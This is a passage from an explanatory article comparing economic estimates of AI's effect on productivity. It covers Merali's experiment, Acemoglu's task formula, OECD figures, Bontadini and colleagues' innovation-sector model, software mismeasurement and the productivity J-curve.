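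The second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025), tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks from their professions. Merali randomly gave each person one of 13 AI models or none. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, mainly because they finished sooner, and graders rated their work more highly. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. About 56% of that improvement came from more training compute and 44% from better algorithms.

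From these results, Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years if running the models stays cheap. This is about 30 times Acemoglu's figure, and larger time savings alone can't explain the difference. Earning 81% more per minute means spending about 45% less time per task. If models keep cutting the remaining time by 8% a year, the saving reaches about 76% after ten years. Replacing the 27% in Acemoglu's formula with 76%, while keeping his other numbers, raises the TFP gain to only 1.9%.

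A gain of 20% therefore requires either that AI affect a far larger share of tasks or that the formula use the increase in output per hour instead of the costs saved. (A task that takes a quarter of the time costs 75% less, but output per hour rises by 300%.) The experiment can't establish how many tasks AI will affect. Its tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and the gains were much smaller on tasks that involved several steps with other software. But the participants had only a chat interface, so today's agents might do better at such tasks.

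Other estimates differ mostly in the values they assume for the same inputs. In a study for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief assume that roughly 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, that employers profitably automate about 20% of those, and that costs fall by about 30%. This adds 0.18 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. They also reviewed forecasts of AI's effect on labour productivity, which ranged from 0.12 points a year, based on Acemoglu's work, to 3.5 points, from McKinsey.

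The 0.12% gain in labour productivity is consistent with Acemoglu's TFP gain of about 0.07% a year. Higher TFP makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, which raises output per hour further. In a standard growth model, the eventual gain in labour productivity is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.55, a TFP gain of 0.066% raises labour productivity by 0.12%.

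### An innovation sector that supplies the rest

Acemoglu's estimate deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI transforms science. The second main method makes innovation central. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, a paper from Imperial College London and other universities, divide the economy into an "upstream" sector that produces knowledge, such as software and designs, and a "downstream" sector that uses it. AI can then raise labour productivity in two ways:

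production effect = upstream sector's share of output × its TFP growth

use effect = income share of software capital × growth of software capital per hour worked

The team applied this to US software between 2017 and 2024. The software industries made up 6.3% of the nonfarm business economy and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year, which gives a production effect of about 0.37 percentage points. Software capital earned 6.9% of income and grew by nearly 10% a year relative to hours worked, which gives a use effect of 0.67 points. The team calculated both effects from more precise figures than these. Together they add up to about 1 point, half of the 2% annual growth in labour productivity. In 2012–17, software contributed 0.4 points of the 0.8% annual growth.

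The paper says that AI can already be seen in the productivity statistics, but it doesn't measure AI separately. It finds that software contributes half of productivity growth, which doesn't mean that AI contributes half, because "software" here includes payroll programs, phone apps and cloud storage, along with R&D on software of every kind. Only about two of the seven years came after ChatGPT's release. The paper acknowledges that more research would be needed to show whether advances in AI caused the acceleration.

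One of the paper's assumptions gives a rough idea of AI's possible share. TFP in the software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in the business sector as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. For its forecast, the team attributes this 2.6-point increase to generative AI. Even if that is right, AI would add only about 0.16 points a year through the production effect (0.063 × 2.6), plus an unknown part of the use effect.

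AI's contribution may well be less, because some of the faster TFP growth in the software industries after 2017 may reflect better measurement of the cloud rather than AI. The US national accounts have adjusted the price of cloud infrastructure for quality since 2016, so improvements in these services now count as higher output. The change did not affect total GDP, but it moved measured growth between industries.

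For the future, Bontadini and colleagues assume that AI makes TFP grow faster upstream than downstream. If ω is the upstream share of output and income, and d the upstream advantage in TFP growth, then

boost to labour productivity growth = ω·d + ω·d / labour's share of income

For the US, the team sets the size of the knowledge sector (ω) at 0.15, the advantage (d) at 2.5 points and the labour share at 0.6. The boost is then 1 point a year, with 0.375 from the production effect and 0.625 from the extra investment it leads to. For Europe, with a smaller knowledge sector (0.10) and an advantage of 1 point, the boost is about 0.3 points. Other plausible values give anything from 0.07 to 2 points, and the model gives no estimate of how long the economy would take to reach that boost.

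| Estimate | What it measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | TFP | 0.07 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | TFP | 0.18 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, US | TFP part of the boost | 0.38 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, US | Labour productivity | 1.0 |
| Merali | Productivity | 1.8 |

The forecast of 1 point is for labour productivity and Acemoglu's 0.07 is for TFP, so comparing them exaggerates the disagreement. Their TFP estimates differ by a factor of about six. Acemoglu also estimates a limited set of cost savings spread over ten years, while Bontadini and colleagues describe a permanently faster growth rate.

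They expect AI to raise productivity growth sooner than earlier technologies did because the industries that produce it are already large. Steam engines improved quickly between 1760 and 1800, but they were such a small part of the British economy that they added only 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Steam-engine production reached 4% of GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Software production and delivery already make up about 4% of GDP in some countries, but AI is only a part of software, so the comparison somewhat overstates AI's size.

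### Better software at the same price

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing revenue by a price index. If a product gets better and its price stays the same, they should record a fall in its quality-adjusted price, but this is hard for software. Microsoft charged $70 a year for a personal subscription to its office software from 2017, and in January 2025 began to charge another $30 for AI features. If statisticians treat the $30 as inflation, real output doesn't change. If they treat it as payment for something new, real output rises by 43%. Even 43% is too low if the features are worth more than $30 to customers.

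For business software, such errors partly cancel out, so they hide less of AI's effect on TFP than one might expect. Suppose software improves by 5 points a year more than the price index shows. The software industries make up 6.3% of the economy, so official growth in output and labour productivity is about 0.3 points too low. But businesses also have more software capital than the statistics show. Software earns 6.9% of income, so the measured contribution of capital is eventually about 0.35 points too low. TFP growth is labour productivity growth minus the contribution of capital, so it comes out almost right.

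The errors don't cancel for software that people use at home, because it isn't an input to any business. If that software improves and the price index doesn't reflect it, measured output growth and TFP growth are both too low. Unmeasured improvements in business software can also lower measured TFP for a few years, because new software counts as output as soon as businesses buy it, while the capital stock takes longer to adjust.

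### Investment that the accounts miss

The US national accounts count software, R&D and artistic works as investment, but not the staff training or reorganisation that businesses often need to use AI well. Data is another large omission. In a survey of about 400 British firms, spending on collecting and organising data was about 10% of market-sector output, compared with about 4% for software. The two categories can overlap in the official accounts, and international rules that treat data as a separate asset have not yet taken effect.

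Such investment distorts national TFP as it does a company's, first lowering it and later raising it. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The error is roughly

error in TFP growth = (income share of unmeasured capital × its growth) − (output share of unmeasured investment × its growth)

Suppose businesses put 2% of output into reorganising around AI, and this spending grows by 50% in a year. Staff spend time on work that doesn't count as output, which on its own makes measured TFP growth 1 percentage point too low. If the knowledge they have already built up earns 2% of income and grows by 20%, it adds back 0.4 points, so measured growth is 0.6 points too low overall. Some years later, the spending is 4% of output and grows by only 5%, while the knowledge earns 4% of income and grows by 15%. Measured TFP growth is then 0.4 points too high.

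The fall in TFP growth from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025 would fit the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit ordinary year-to-year variation or an AI effect close to zero. In an article that Bontadini and colleagues cite, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek argue that the dip should be smaller for AI than for steam or electricity, because businesses can often add AI to computers and software they already have. This is true of chatbots but less true of factories, and the study of US manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues did find a dip.

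If the dip is small, low TFP growth is more likely to mean that AI has not yet had much effect. To tell whether it is small, statisticians would need to know how much time staff spend on training and reorganisation. The British survey tried to measure the equivalent for data by asking how employees used their time.

### Why faster AI research may leave little trace

METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. National TFP figures could hardly reflect this yet, because the latest is for 2025 and covers only three months of the faster improvement. The only figures for 2026 are for labour productivity, which grew 2.1% in nonfarm businesses in the year to the third quarter (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), about the same as the 2.2% growth in 2025.

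Later figures may not show much either. Statisticians value R&D largely at what it costs, including staff, materials and the use of computers, so if a laboratory learns twice as much from the same budget, its recorded R&D is about the same. Even if research were measured perfectly, the effect on TFP would be small. If AI laboratories' research cost 0.2% of national output and became twice as productive, national TFP would rise once by about 0.2%, which is the size of the revision to the 2024 figure.

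The larger effect would come from people using better models, and its size depends on how much of the economy's work AI affects. In Merali's experiment, one year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%. Two years of progress in a single year would cut it by about 15%. If this applied to the 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate, with labour at 53% of costs, better models would add about 0.4% a year to TFP instead of 0.2%. Economists would struggle to detect that difference of 0.2 points in TFP growth figures that moved by 0.7 points between 2024 and 2025. If it applied to all of the 20% of tasks that are exposed to AI, the difference would be about 0.8 points, which would be easy to detect after a few years.

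Both calculations assume that people start using each new model at once and get the full benefit. But Merali found that although models trained with more compute produced better work on their own, the quality of what people produced with them didn't improve from one generation to the next. People seemed to stop once the work was good enough. If so, faster AI research would save them time without improving what they make.

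Other work can also limit the gain, as reviewing and testing limit software releases. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. In this model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still depend on people hold growth back. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, however, growth could accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.
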